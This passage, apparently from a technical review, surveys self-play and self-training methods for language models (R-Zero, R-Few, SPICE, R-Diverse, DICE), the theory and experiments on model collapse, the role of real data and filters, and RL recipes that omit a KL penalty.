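Chen and colleagues tested DICE on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with its own. The next table gives win rates in percent, adjusted so that longer responses have no advantage. Before the DICE rounds, the Zephyr model scored 12.7 and the Llama model 18.2.

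| Source of preference pairs | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3 8B, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| Model's written verdicts | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| DICE | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

DICE gained 8.0 points on Zephyr and 9.4 on Llama. Training only on the original pairs ruined the Zephyr model in the second round, so old preference data isn't a safe anchor by itself. Chen and colleagues tried replay shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% on Zephyr, and 50% worked best.

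However, the replay contributed little to the first-round gain. A separate experiment on Zephyr varied both the replay and the length penalty:

| | Model's own pairs only | Half original pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| Length penalty | 18.9 | 19.0 |

Without the length penalty, the preferred response was on average about 1,000 characters longer than the rejected one, and the model learned to write long-winded responses. Replay raised the adjusted win rate by 2.6 points but did not shorten the responses. With the length penalty, replay added only 0.15 points, too small a gain to be meaningful.

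Replay could matter more in later rounds. In the first round, the implicit reward reflects what the model learned from the original pairs. In the second, the reward compares the model after round 1 with the model before it, so it reflects what the model learned in round 1. Without replay, the model would have learned this entirely from its own judgements. Even with replay, Chen and colleagues did not see improvement continue beyond three rounds.

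The DICE paper calls the replayed pairs human preference data, but they come from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated responses from other language models. The DICE results are therefore evidence about replaying trusted pairs, whether or not humans judged them.

### R-Zero and its shrinking range of questions

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removes human questions and answers from the training loop. Two copies of a base model take turns training. One, the Challenger, writes questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each one several times. The Challenger earns the most reward when the Solver's most common answer accounts for half of its attempts, a sign that the question is difficult but solvable. It loses reward for questions worded like others in the same batch. The Solver then trains on the new questions, treating its most common answer to each as correct.

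R-Zero improves models at first. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on general reasoning tests rose by 3.8 points after three rounds. When Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for longer in *R-Diverse*, the 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score reached 49.1 after three rounds but fell to 42.9 after five, almost back to the base model's 42.6. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 54.7 to 53.1.

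*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* found that R-Zero's questions lost variety during training. A score based on how many different pairs of adjacent words the questions contain fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. The score then recovered, but only because the questions became extremely long, and longer text contains more word pairs.

R-Zero's penalty for repetition misses much of this because it compares only the wording of questions within one batch. The Challenger can reuse a question from an earlier round, or reword a puzzle about chickens and rabbits as one about cars and wheels. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones, the share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84% over the run.

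### R-Few: human questions as a guide

R-Few, the method that *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs* introduced in December 2025, adds a small pool of what it calls human-labelled questions and answers to R-Zero. The pool is a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, or about 2,300 or 11,600 of its 232,000 questions. After a short round of SFT that teaches the Challenger the required format, the loop repeats these steps:

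1. A program draws between zero and five examples from the pool and puts them in the Challenger's prompt. When it draws none, the Challenger works as it does in R-Zero.
2. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver tries each one eight times. If the estimated success rate is p, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repetition. A question solved four times out of eight earns 1, one solved six times earns 0.5, and one solved every time earns 0.
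3. After five Challenger updates, the program combines the new questions with the human pool and keeps only those of middling difficulty, with success rates from about 30% to 70%.
4. The Solver trains on what remains for ten updates, with extra weight on the human examples.

Training for both models also includes a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. The next table gives average scores on five mathematics tests and four general reasoning tests. General-Reasoner was trained with RL on all of WebInstruct and generated no questions of its own.

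| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the pool | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the pool | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few's questions also kept a stable length and variety throughout training. With 5% of the data, the 8B R-Few model did slightly better than General-Reasoner, but that lead depends on AMC (a set of competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond (a small set of graduate-level science questions). On the other seven tests, General-Reasoner averages 56.6 and R-Few 56.0.

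### Human examples or a better curriculum

R-Few's gain over R-Zero could come from the examples in the Challenger's prompt, the human questions in the Solver's training data, the difficulty filter or the Challenger's warm-up. The paper's ablations remove some of these one at a time. Combining its separate averages for mathematics and general reasoning gives the following scores for the 8B model:

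| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| R-Zero | 53.7 |
| R-Few without training the Challenger | 54.4 |
| R-Few without the warm-up | 55.2 |
| R-Few without the difficulty filter | 55.3 |
| R-Few | 56.7 |

Removing the filter loses 1.4 of the 3.0 points that R-Few gained over R-Zero. If the effects add up, which they may not, the human examples and the warm-up together account for the other 1.6. No run removes only the human data, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from that data.

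A comparison with ordinary RL on the same 11,600 questions is also missing. General-Reasoner's score shows that labelled questions can produce a large gain without self-play, so some of R-Few's advantage may come from training the Solver on good questions with known answers rather than from steadier question-writing.

The human data seems to have some effect of its own. When the researchers drew the pool from a single subject, the model usually improved most in that subject, and mathematics helped across the widest range of subjects. A difficulty filter would not produce that pattern. R-Few's questions also stayed varied, which suggests that the examples in the prompt helped, because the filter acts on the Solver's data and affects the Challenger only indirectly. The paper also describes a reward for resembling the human questions, but neither the reward formula nor the algorithm includes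 it, so it is unclear whether the runs used it.

It is also unclear how much of R-Few's pool is human-written. The R-Few paper describes WebInstruct as "mined from the web". People probably wrote most of the original questions, for example on education sites and forums, but language models helped extract the questions and filter the answers. The pool is therefore closer to web questions cleaned up by models than to human demonstrations.

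### SPICE: documents in place of example questions

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the Challenger a passage from a document instead of example questions. The Challenger writes a question about the passage and takes the answer from it. The same model then has to answer the question without seeing the passage. The corpus's 20,000 documents come from web collections on mathematics and general topics and need no prepared questions or labels.

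In SPICE, the text anchors the answers as well as the questions. The training label comes from the passage, whereas in R-Zero a popular wrong answer becomes the label. The model still chooses the answer, so it can misread the passage, and the passage itself can be wrong. The passage also gives the Challenger information that the Reasoner (SPICE's name for the Solver) may not have, which makes it easier to keep writing hard questions. As the Challenger trained, the share of its questions that a fixed earlier version of the Reasoner solved fell from 55% to 35%.

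Liu and colleagues report gains over the base model of 9.1 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 5.7 for Qwen3-8B-Base, more than R-Zero achieved in their tests. They call the documents critical for sustained improvement. But the documents change the source of the answers as well as the topics, so the comparison with R-Zero doesn't isolate the effect of human authorship.

In the R-Few paper's table, SPICE scores 51.4 on the 4B model, against 50.7 for the version of R-Few that uses 5% of the pool. On the 8B model, SPICE scores 55.4 and the same version of R-Few scores 56.7. Neither gap is reliable, because the R-Few researchers ran the base model and R-Zero themselves but copied SPICE's scores from its own paper, and test set-ups can differ a lot. For the same untrained 4B model on the same school mathematics test, the R-Few paper reports 72.6% and the *R-Diverse* paper reports 87.8%.

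### Varying who wrote the examples

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to put bugs into working programs and then fix them. Unit tests checked whether a bug broke the program and whether a repair worked, and the model earned a reward for writing bugs that it repaired only some of the time. Unit tests don't measure whether a bug is realistic. The model drifted toward strange, difficult bugs, and its ability to repair human-written ones rose and then fell.

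Choi and colleagues used 900 reference bugs to anchor the self-play loop. The fixer sometimes trained on a reference bug instead of a generated one, and the bug-writer earned extra reward for edits that resembled the references. Ordinary self-play repaired 29.1% of the test bugs. Adding reference bugs to the fixer's training raised this to 29.5%, the similarity reward alone raised it to 30.9%, and the two together raised it to 36.1%. Training the fixer on real bugs helped much more when the similarity reward also kept the bug-writer from drifting.

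They then changed which bugs were in the reference pool. The test bugs came from four sources: bugs that annotators put into correct programs, faulty model-written programs that annotators had edited, unedited mistakes by Qwen-7B, and unedited mistakes by GPT-OSS-20B. The next table gives the percentage of test bugs repaired.

| Reference bugs | Human | Human-edited | Qwen | GPT-OSS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
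| None | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Human only | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 32.0 |
| Model only | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 | 34.4 |
| All four sources | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

The paper's printed averages for the human-only and model-only pools are swapped, which makes human references look better. The averages shown here are calculated from the scores for the four sources. By these averages, model-written references did better overall. Human references did better only on human bugs, by about two points, or about three of the 127 test bugs from that source.

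This is evidence that an anchor doesn't have to be human to work. The mixed pool was best on average, mainly because of the model-written bugs, so variety in the references seems to matter more than who wrote them. The test somewhat favours model-written references, since half of its bugs are unedited model mistakes. The human bugs were also artificial, because annotators inserted them on purpose, whereas the models made theirs while trying to solve the task.

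In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) separate the examples from the rest of the method more cleanly than R-Few does. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. One copy of the model, the Solver, attempted the proofs. For each theorem it had not yet proved, a second copy, the Conjecturer, wrote a simpler, related one for practice. A third copy, the Guide, scored each new theorem for relevance and clarity.

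Two of their runs had no Guide and rewarded the Conjecturer only for difficulty. One run gave the Conjecturer an unsolved theorem before it wrote, while the other gave it only a fixed general prompt. The researchers' fitted curve projected an eventual solve rate of 65.5% for the first run, clearly better than ordinary RL. The second run produced plenty of difficult theorems but did no better than ordinary RL. Restoring the Guide raised the projected rate to 67.1%, a small gain compared with the effect of showing the Conjecturer real problems.

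Most of the theorems began as school to undergraduate-level problems, which models then translated into Lean. The researchers also measured success on these problems, so the result shows that practice relevant to the target helps, but gives little evidence about whether it matters who wrote the target problems.

Without the Guide, the practice theorems eventually became unnatural even with real problems in the prompt. More than 80% had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with under 10% of the originals, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. R-Few's questions stayed stable, but it trained its Challenger for only 50 steps, and they may not have stayed that way in a longer run.

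### Keeping questions varied without human examples

R-Diverse avoids R-Zero's decline without human examples, so they are not the only cure. It keeps R-Zero's loop but stores every valid question from earlier rounds and penalises new ones that resemble them. To compare more than the wording, it has a coding model translate each question into a short program and then compares the programs. It also mixes some of its own old questions into the Solver's training. Accuracy rose through all five rounds, reaching 52.6 on mathematics for the 4B model, compared with 42.9 for R-Zero.

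On the five mathematics tests that R-Few and R-Diverse share, R-Few with 5% of its pool improved the 8B model by 7.7 points and R-Diverse improved it by 9.0, each measured against the base score in its own paper. A loop can therefore match R-Few's gains in mathematics without any human examples in its data, though the set-ups differ, so the results don't show that R-Diverse is better. R-Diverse's ablations suggest that the penalty on old questions is its most important part, since removing the whole memory mechanism lowered the 4B model's score by 3.0 points.

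*Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, has a simpler way to keep its tasks varied. A program randomly picks a subject, a type of conversation, the number of tools available and the number of tool calls required, and adds them to the generator's prompt. People still design the list of choices. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) similarly says that self-play in general "does not eliminate curation" but moves it into whatever turns the model's output into feedback. The primer counts a Python interpreter or a majority vote as an anchor, which is a much broader use of the word than one that requires human data.

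Human examples may still help a model write a wider range of questions than it would unaided. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. Without examples, the two models with the most varied output, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, produced an estimated 12 and 11 kinds. A set of 175 human-written tasks contained an estimated 20, and prompts that drew on the whole set produced 29. Methods that built on one example at a time, or on a few in the prompt, produced variety closer to that of the human-written set.

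That experiment had no training loop and didn't compare the human examples with equally varied ones from a model, so it doesn't show that human authorship was responsible. Yu and colleagues add that earlier work has largely ignored how much seed data a loop needs and how closely it should match the tasks the model will face.

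## How much human data repeated self-training needs

The amount of human data a self-training loop needs depends on how its errors build up from round to round. Researchers have studied this most closely in model collapse, the loss of quality or variety that can occur when each generation of a generative model trains on the previous generation's output. Most of these studies use no grader, and each model only learns to imitate its training data, so any losses come from the imitation itself.

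### A Gaussian that copies itself

Take a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 as the original source. Each generation does the following:

1. Draw 100 samples from the current distribution, which at the start is the original source.
2. Take their average as the new mean, and their average squared distance from it as the new variance.
3. Make the normal distribution with that mean and variance the current one.

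If the current variance is v, the samples' expected average squared distance from the current mean is also v. But step 2 measures distance from the samples' own average, which is a little closer to them. That average has a variance of v/100, so the expected new variance is v − v/100 = 0.99v. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ times the original, or about 37% of it.

The missing v/100 reappears as movement of the mean. Each generation shifts the mean by a random amount with variance v/100, and nothing pulls it back. After t generations its expected squared distance from 0 is

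(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ᵗ⁻¹) / 100 = 1 − 0.99ᵗ.

At t = 100 this is 0.63, so the mean is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation away from where it started. The model becomes both narrow and centred in the wrong place. A few runs that happen to keep more variance raise the average to 37%, but the typical run keeps only about 13%.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that collapse also occurs when step 2 divides by 99 instead of 100. Dividing by 99 keeps the expected variance at 1, but the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average stays at 1 because a shrinking fraction of runs have increasingly large variances.

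Now suppose that 10 of each 100 samples come fresh from the original source. Let v be the model's expected variance and s the expected squared error of its mean. The samples' average squared distance from 0 is 0.1 + 0.9(v + s), and the new v and s divide this total between them. Their sum therefore settles at 1. The new mean keeps nine tenths of the old error and picks up sampling noise:

new s = 0.81s + (0.1 + 0.9v)/100.

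Setting the new s equal to the old one, with v = 1 − s, gives s = 0.01/0.199 ≈ 0.05. The variance settles near 95%. The same calculation for other shares gives these long-run values:

| Real samples in each 100 | Variance | Typical error of the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

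Even one real sample in 100 prevents complete collapse. In the replay theory for supervised training, by contrast, 5% old data preserved only 5% of the old behaviour. A small share does more here because the synthetic samples also approximate the original distribution, so the real ones only have to correct errors. (R-Few's 1% and 5% were shares of a source dataset, not of the training mix, so they don't correspond to rows of this table.)

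Reusing the same ten real samples every time also prevents collapse, but the model then stays close to those ten and reproduces their sampling error. On average the variance ends at 0.86, and the mean is off by 0.38 standard deviations.

A language model can lose rare phrases more abruptly. If a phrase has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the next training set contains 1,000 phrases, there is a 37% chance that it never appears. If it doesn't, a model that exactly matched the observed frequencies would never write it again. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare events early collapse. In late collapse, the model's distribution barely resembles the original and usually has much less variety.

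### Collapse in language and image models

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then produced a continuation for every 64-token block of the training set, and they trained the next generation of the model on those continuations. They measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) on real text. Perplexity was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real text.

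Perplexity got worse, apparently by 20 to 28 points, when later generations were trained without any of the original text. The paper reports only minor degradation when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text. By the ninth generation of one chain, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

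This is decent evidence that a little real text helps, but the runs with original text also made ten passes through the data instead of five. In addition, the models wrote their continuations with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling at random, and that narrows the output by itself. A later paper, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), notes that any further training changes a model, which also complicates comparing later generations to the first. As a control, it trains a second series of models on the same number of tokens of fresh real text.

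*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared fixed real data with fresh real data, mostly using image generators. When a face generator trained only on its predecessors' output, quality and variety both fell within five generations. Keeping the full set of real photographs in every generation's training data slowed the decline but did not stop it.

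Fresh real data worked better than fixed real data. In tests with Gaussians and handwritten digits, the error levelled off at a value that depended on the amounts of real and synthetic data, not on how good the first model was. One test used 100 new real samples and 900 synthetic ones per generation. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that fixed real data only delays the decline, while enough fresh data can prevent it.

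### A condition for stability

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, disagree about fixed data. They prove that retraining is stable if the first model is good enough and each round uses enough real data relative to synthetic data, even if the real data never change. The condition is

λ · (1 + Lε/α) < ½.

Here λ is the number of synthetic samples per real one, and ε is the distance between the real distribution and the best model of the chosen type. The constant α measures how sharply the real data pin down the model's parameters, and L how much that sharpness can change when the data shift slightly. Call the left side k. Near the best model, each round multiplies the remaining error by at most k/(1 − k), which is below 1 exactly when k is below ½. (The paper's conclusion prints 1 in place of ½, but the theorem uses ½.)

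If the model type can represent the data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition is λ < ½, or more than two real samples for every synthetic one. The proof also assumes Lε < α, so in the worst case it requires about four real samples per synthetic one, which is a lot for a method meant to reduce the need for human data.

The condition is sufficient for stability, but Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether anything like it is necessary. In the Gaussian example with ten real samples in 100, the loop still settles even though λ is 9, 18 times the limit. In Bertrand and colleagues' image experiments, a diffusion model trained on small photographs of objects and animals stayed stable at every ratio they tried, up to one synthetic image per real one, which is twice the theorem's limit. On faces, the same type of model was stable only when λ was below about 0.5.

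Bertrand and colleagues disagree with Alemohammad and colleagues less than it appears. In the face experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, each generation added its images to a growing pool, so λ rose every round and would eventually break the condition. They also trained every model from scratch, while Bertrand and colleagues fine-tuned the previous model and assumed that training started close to the best model.

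### Replacing data or accumulating it

A growing pool does not have to end in collapse, though. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data each round with adding the new synthetic data to everything collected so far. They worked out the theory for linear regression, where each model learns to predict a number from several inputs and then labels data for the next model. Let c be the test error after the first round, which uses only real data. After n rounds the error is

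- with replacement, c · n;
- with accumulation, c · (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²).

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With replacement, each model keeps all of the previous model's error and adds a full round of new noise. With accumulation, the batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the model only 1/i as much and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error.

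Accumulation also increases the amount of data, but this doesn't by itself explain why it works. If a purely synthetic dataset grows at the same rate, each model still inherits all of its predecessor's error, and round i adds about c/i, so the total error grows without limit.

| Round | Replace | Replace with a larger synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
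| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

(Errors as multiples of c.)

Under accumulation, the real data's share of the pool falls toward zero and is only 1% after 100 rounds, so not every loop needs a minimum percentage of real data. The real data keep their influence because the first model trained on them alone, and every later batch comes from a model that also trained on them.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Test loss rose over the rounds when generated stories replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when they were added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original "real" stories, so these runs show the value of keeping the original data, whether or not humans wrote it. In a similar test on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

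That slow rise would count as failure under Alemohammad and colleagues' definition, which is a growing distance from the real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only an error that grows without limit, so an error that rises by 64% and then stops is a success by their definition, even though it is a collapse by the first.

Accumulation needs more compute with each generation, because the hundredth model trains on 100 times as much data as the first. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested a fixed compute budget in *Collapse or Thrive?*. All data stay in the pool, but each model trains on a random subset of constant size. Across five types of task, including pretraining and fine-tuning language models, the loss was worse than with full accumulation and better than with replacement. It usually reached a plateau, so a fixed budget doesn't normally bring back runaway collapse,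 at least over the generations they ran.

They also calculated what full accumulation does to a Gaussian. With n samples per round, the expected variance approaches

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

of its original value. For n = 100 that is 98.4%, better than the 95% from mixing in ten fresh real samples. The comparison flatters accumulation, since by round 100 it fits the model to 10,000 samples instead of 100.

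Keeping old data protects a model but may not improve it. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that accumulation cannot improve performance over the rounds in its statistical model. In the regression formula, too, error is lowest in round 1. However, Kazdan and colleagues saw lower loss in some cases, including the children's stories, probably because synthetic samples filled gaps between the real ones.

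### How heavily to weight real data

A developer who has both real and synthetic data can also choose how much weight each gets. Suppose that each generation estimates an unknown mean from 100 fresh real samples and 100 samples from the previous model, all with a variance of 1. It gives weight w to the real average and 1 − w to the synthetic one. If e is the previous model's expected squared error, the new error is

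w²/100 + (1 − w)² · (e + 1/100).

Setting this equal to e gives the long-run error, shown here relative to using the 100 real samples alone:

| Weight on real data | Long-run error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

The best weight solves w² + w = 1, so it is about 0.618. Synthetic samples help because they carry information from earlier real batches that the current batch lacks, but weighting them too heavily lets old errors persist.

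Recent theory finds the same pattern in richer models. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) derives a U-shaped curve for test error as the synthetic share rises. The best ratio depends on how far apart the real and synthetic distributions are. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) studies regression with fresh real data in every round, including models with more parameters than data points. In all the settings it covers, the best weight on real data is at least one half.

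In these results, synthetic data can still be useful mainly because part of its error is random and averages out. Systematic error remains however many samples there are. For example, if half of the data come from a model whose mean is off by 0.2, the combined mean is off by 0.1. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves more generally that with a fixed synthetic share p, an error proportional to p² remains even with unlimited data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimation also speeds up collapse over repeated rounds.

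The more real data a developer has, the less synthetic data can help. Kazdan and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on different mixtures of real and synthetic data. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,024 synthetic ones gave the lowest loss. With more real examples, synthetic data almost always hurt. Some purely real datasets beat mixtures that contained ten times as many real examples. Both the number of real examples and their share of the mix affected the loss, so a developer can't judge how much human data is enough from its percentage alone.

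Pretraining results support the same conclusion. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues pretrained models on different proportions of synthetic text and found that performance fell as the proportion rose.

The variety of the human data matters too. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compares ways to add training examples in mathematics and physics on a fixed budget. Adding a new real question helped more than adding another model-written answer to an existing question. When the total number of examples was equal, however, extra answers helped more than questions that a model derived from the existing ones. That result is specific to a fixed budget and to questions built directly on the existing ones, but it suggests that human effort is more useful for adding questions than for adding answers to each.

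*Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) considers a simple diffusion model that trained on purely synthetic data until its last generation. To keep the error under control after i generations, the last one needs a share of real data on the order of (i − 1)/i, or about 90% after ten. Alternatively, the number of samples can grow with the fourth power of the generation number. A loop that waits until the end to add human data may therefore need far more of it than one that adds a little in every generation.

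### What a filter changes

All of these loops train on the model's output without grading it. Adding a good enough grader can turn decline into improvement.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small transformer on 200,000 examples to compute a matrix's eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise it. Its top answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of test matrices. When it generated 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the model rated an accurate candidate most probable for only 19.2%.

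They then trained new models on its answers. Without a filter, even 10 million answers, 50 times the original data, produced a model worse than the one that generated them. Keeping only answers within 1% of the truth nearly doubled the accuracy.

A filter doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the generator gets a fraction p of its answers wrong, and the filter keeps a correct answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. The kept data contain more correct answers than wrong ones if (1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as

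p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Feng and colleagues prove that, for a simple two-way classifier with unlimited data, this limit separates complete success from complete failure. Suppose the generator is wrong 80% of the time. Without a filter, the limit is 50%, so training fails. A filter that keeps 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones raises the limit to 82%. Training then succeeds, even though 47% of the kept answers are wrong. With real models and finite data, the shift from failure to success is more gradual.

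Which filter will work well is surprisingly hard to predict. In a test on news summaries, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a large dataset, had it summarise all the articles, and kept a fraction of the results. Filtering with Llama 3, which writes better summaries, worked about as well as random selection. Selection by Llama 2 itself worked better, and training on the summaries it selected produced a model that outperformed the one that wrote them.

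The best filter compared each synthetic summary with the one a professional had written. Training on the eighth of the synthetic summaries that this filter kept gave a better model than training directly on all the human summaries, but every selection still depended on the human data. Even the gain from Llama 2's own selections relied on new human writing, because many of the articles it summarised were not in its training data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* makes the general point that an external verifier, either a person or a better model, prevents collapse by adding information that the loop lacks.

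The risk is that a filter also narrows the model toward whatever it favours. Suppose people choose the better of two samples, the next model trains on the winners, and style A beats style B 60% of the time. If A's share is p, its next share is

p² + 1.2p(1 − p).

Starting from 50%, A reaches 55% after one round and 89% after ten. It approaches 100% with further rounds, so a mild majority preference eventually leaves almost no trace of the other style. If a tenth of the training data comes from the original source, where the styles are equally common, A settles at 79% instead. The same 10% protects less here than in the plain Gaussian case because it has to offset a steady push in one direction as well as random errors.

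Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2024 that repeated self-training on curated data optimises the curators' preferences. This improves the model if those preferences capture everything that matters, but otherwise it over-optimises them.

Developers often make image generators favour typical outputs, which look better but vary less. Alemohammad and colleagues found that after ten generations of self-training without this bias, a model's handwritten digits were illegible. With the bias, the digits stayed legible, but the model produced little more than one version of each. When a Gaussian is repeatedly fitted to its own samples, sampling with 80% of the fitted variance leaves about a tenth of the original variance after ten generations.

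*From Collapse to Improvement* observes that nobody has thoroughly evaluated how well curation and filtering prevent collapse. Feng and colleagues' success with eigenvalues is solid, but it provides little evidence about the variety of open-ended writing, because each matrix has only one correct set of eigenvalues.

### A limit on closed loops, or an outdated worry

In the pessimistic view, collapse is a basic limit on any system that learns from itself. The review *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) concludes that adding fixed or fresh real data gives "only temporary relief", since high-quality real data is often scarce and the right balance is hard to maintain. Shumailov and colleagues think developers will need lasting access to the original data and a continuing supply of human-written text. They suggest that whoever collected web text before language models became common has an advantage.

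In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture from his 2026 course, Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry". He argues that it mostly happens when a single model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output. Developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several different teacher models, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. For fine-tuning examples, he says, synthetic data has largely replaced human writing, because few human writers can match a strong model at scale.

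The two sides mostly accept the same mathematics but disagree about which data a developer will have. Shumailov's theorem assumes that each generation's data replace the previous generation's. Developers rarely have a reason to delete their original data, and if they keep it, the results on accumulation apply. Kazdan and colleagues therefore consider collapse of future web-trained models unlikely, and add that their experiments were pessimistic because they didn't filter the data.

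They also assume that new real data will keep arriving. This is plausible for the web as a whole, but developers who can't tell human text from model text can't control the weight that each gets, so the optimal-weight results are of little practical use to them.

Synthetic data also differ in whether they bring in outside information. A small model that learns from a stronger one receives information it never had, and most of the successes behind Lambert's view are of this kind. He points out that the most advanced models have no stronger model to learn from. Their developers therefore have fewer of his remedies available and depend more on human data and filters. Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests that they still need it.

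## Training without a human anchor

Many recent RL recipes train language models without a KL penalty toward a fixed reference model. The argument for omitting it is that a verifiable reward, such as a check against an answer key, is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so the policy can move further before the measured reward stops tracking quality. A policy that learns from its own samples also tends to change gradually, so it may keep its old abilities without a penalty. If both points hold, the penalty mainly slows learning. This argument applies only to training after pretraining, since all of these models first learned from human-written text.

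### Recipes with and without the penalty

In 2025, DAPO dropped the KL penalty from GRPO. According to Wang and colleagues, DAPO argued that a model learning to reason at length may need to move far from its starting point, so there is no reason to prevent it. In the same year, the Open-Reasoner-Zero project trained a reasoning model with plain PPO, rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. GLM-5, a 2026 open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also has no KL penalty. Lambert quotes its developers as saying they left it out "to accelerate RL improvement".

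Lambert adds that Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. K2's loss kept the policy close only to the recent version that had generated the samples. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats this as resetting the reference at every iteration. K2 also had its PTX loss, so a recipe without a KL penalty can still have an anchor.

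Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked K3 fourth of 580 models. A developer can therefore get close to the frontier without a fixed reference model. The ranking can't show whether a small reference-model penalty would have made K3 better or worse.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, with automatic tests as the reward. Without a KL penalty, training often collapsed after about 300 steps. Lambert, who worked on the project, reports that a small penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero.

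The team instead stabilized training by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, sampling 32 attempts per task rather than 8, and making the sandboxes that run the tasks more reliable. Better sandboxes alone could allow a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps to train smoothly to 1,000. Some collapses that look like harmful drift may therefore come from engineering faults, which a KL penalty would only partly hide.

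Training without a penalty did not seem to harm related skills. The 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult terminal tasks, rose from 20.5% to 29.6%. With the same tools, its scores rose from 46.2% to 55.3% on fixing bugs in real software and from 72.2% to 93.3% on competition mathematics. Ivison and colleagues did not test skills further from the training tasks, such as translation or creative writing.

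They also had the untrained 9-billion-parameter model write, check and repair about 3,100 tasks of its own. RL on these tasks raised its Terminal-Bench score to 27.3%. This was most of the gain that RL on the main dataset had produced, and stronger models had written and repaired that dataset. The self-training loop used no human examples, although people had designed the lists of subjects and skills that the tasks drew on. It ran for only one round, so it doesn't show whether errors would build up over repeated rounds.

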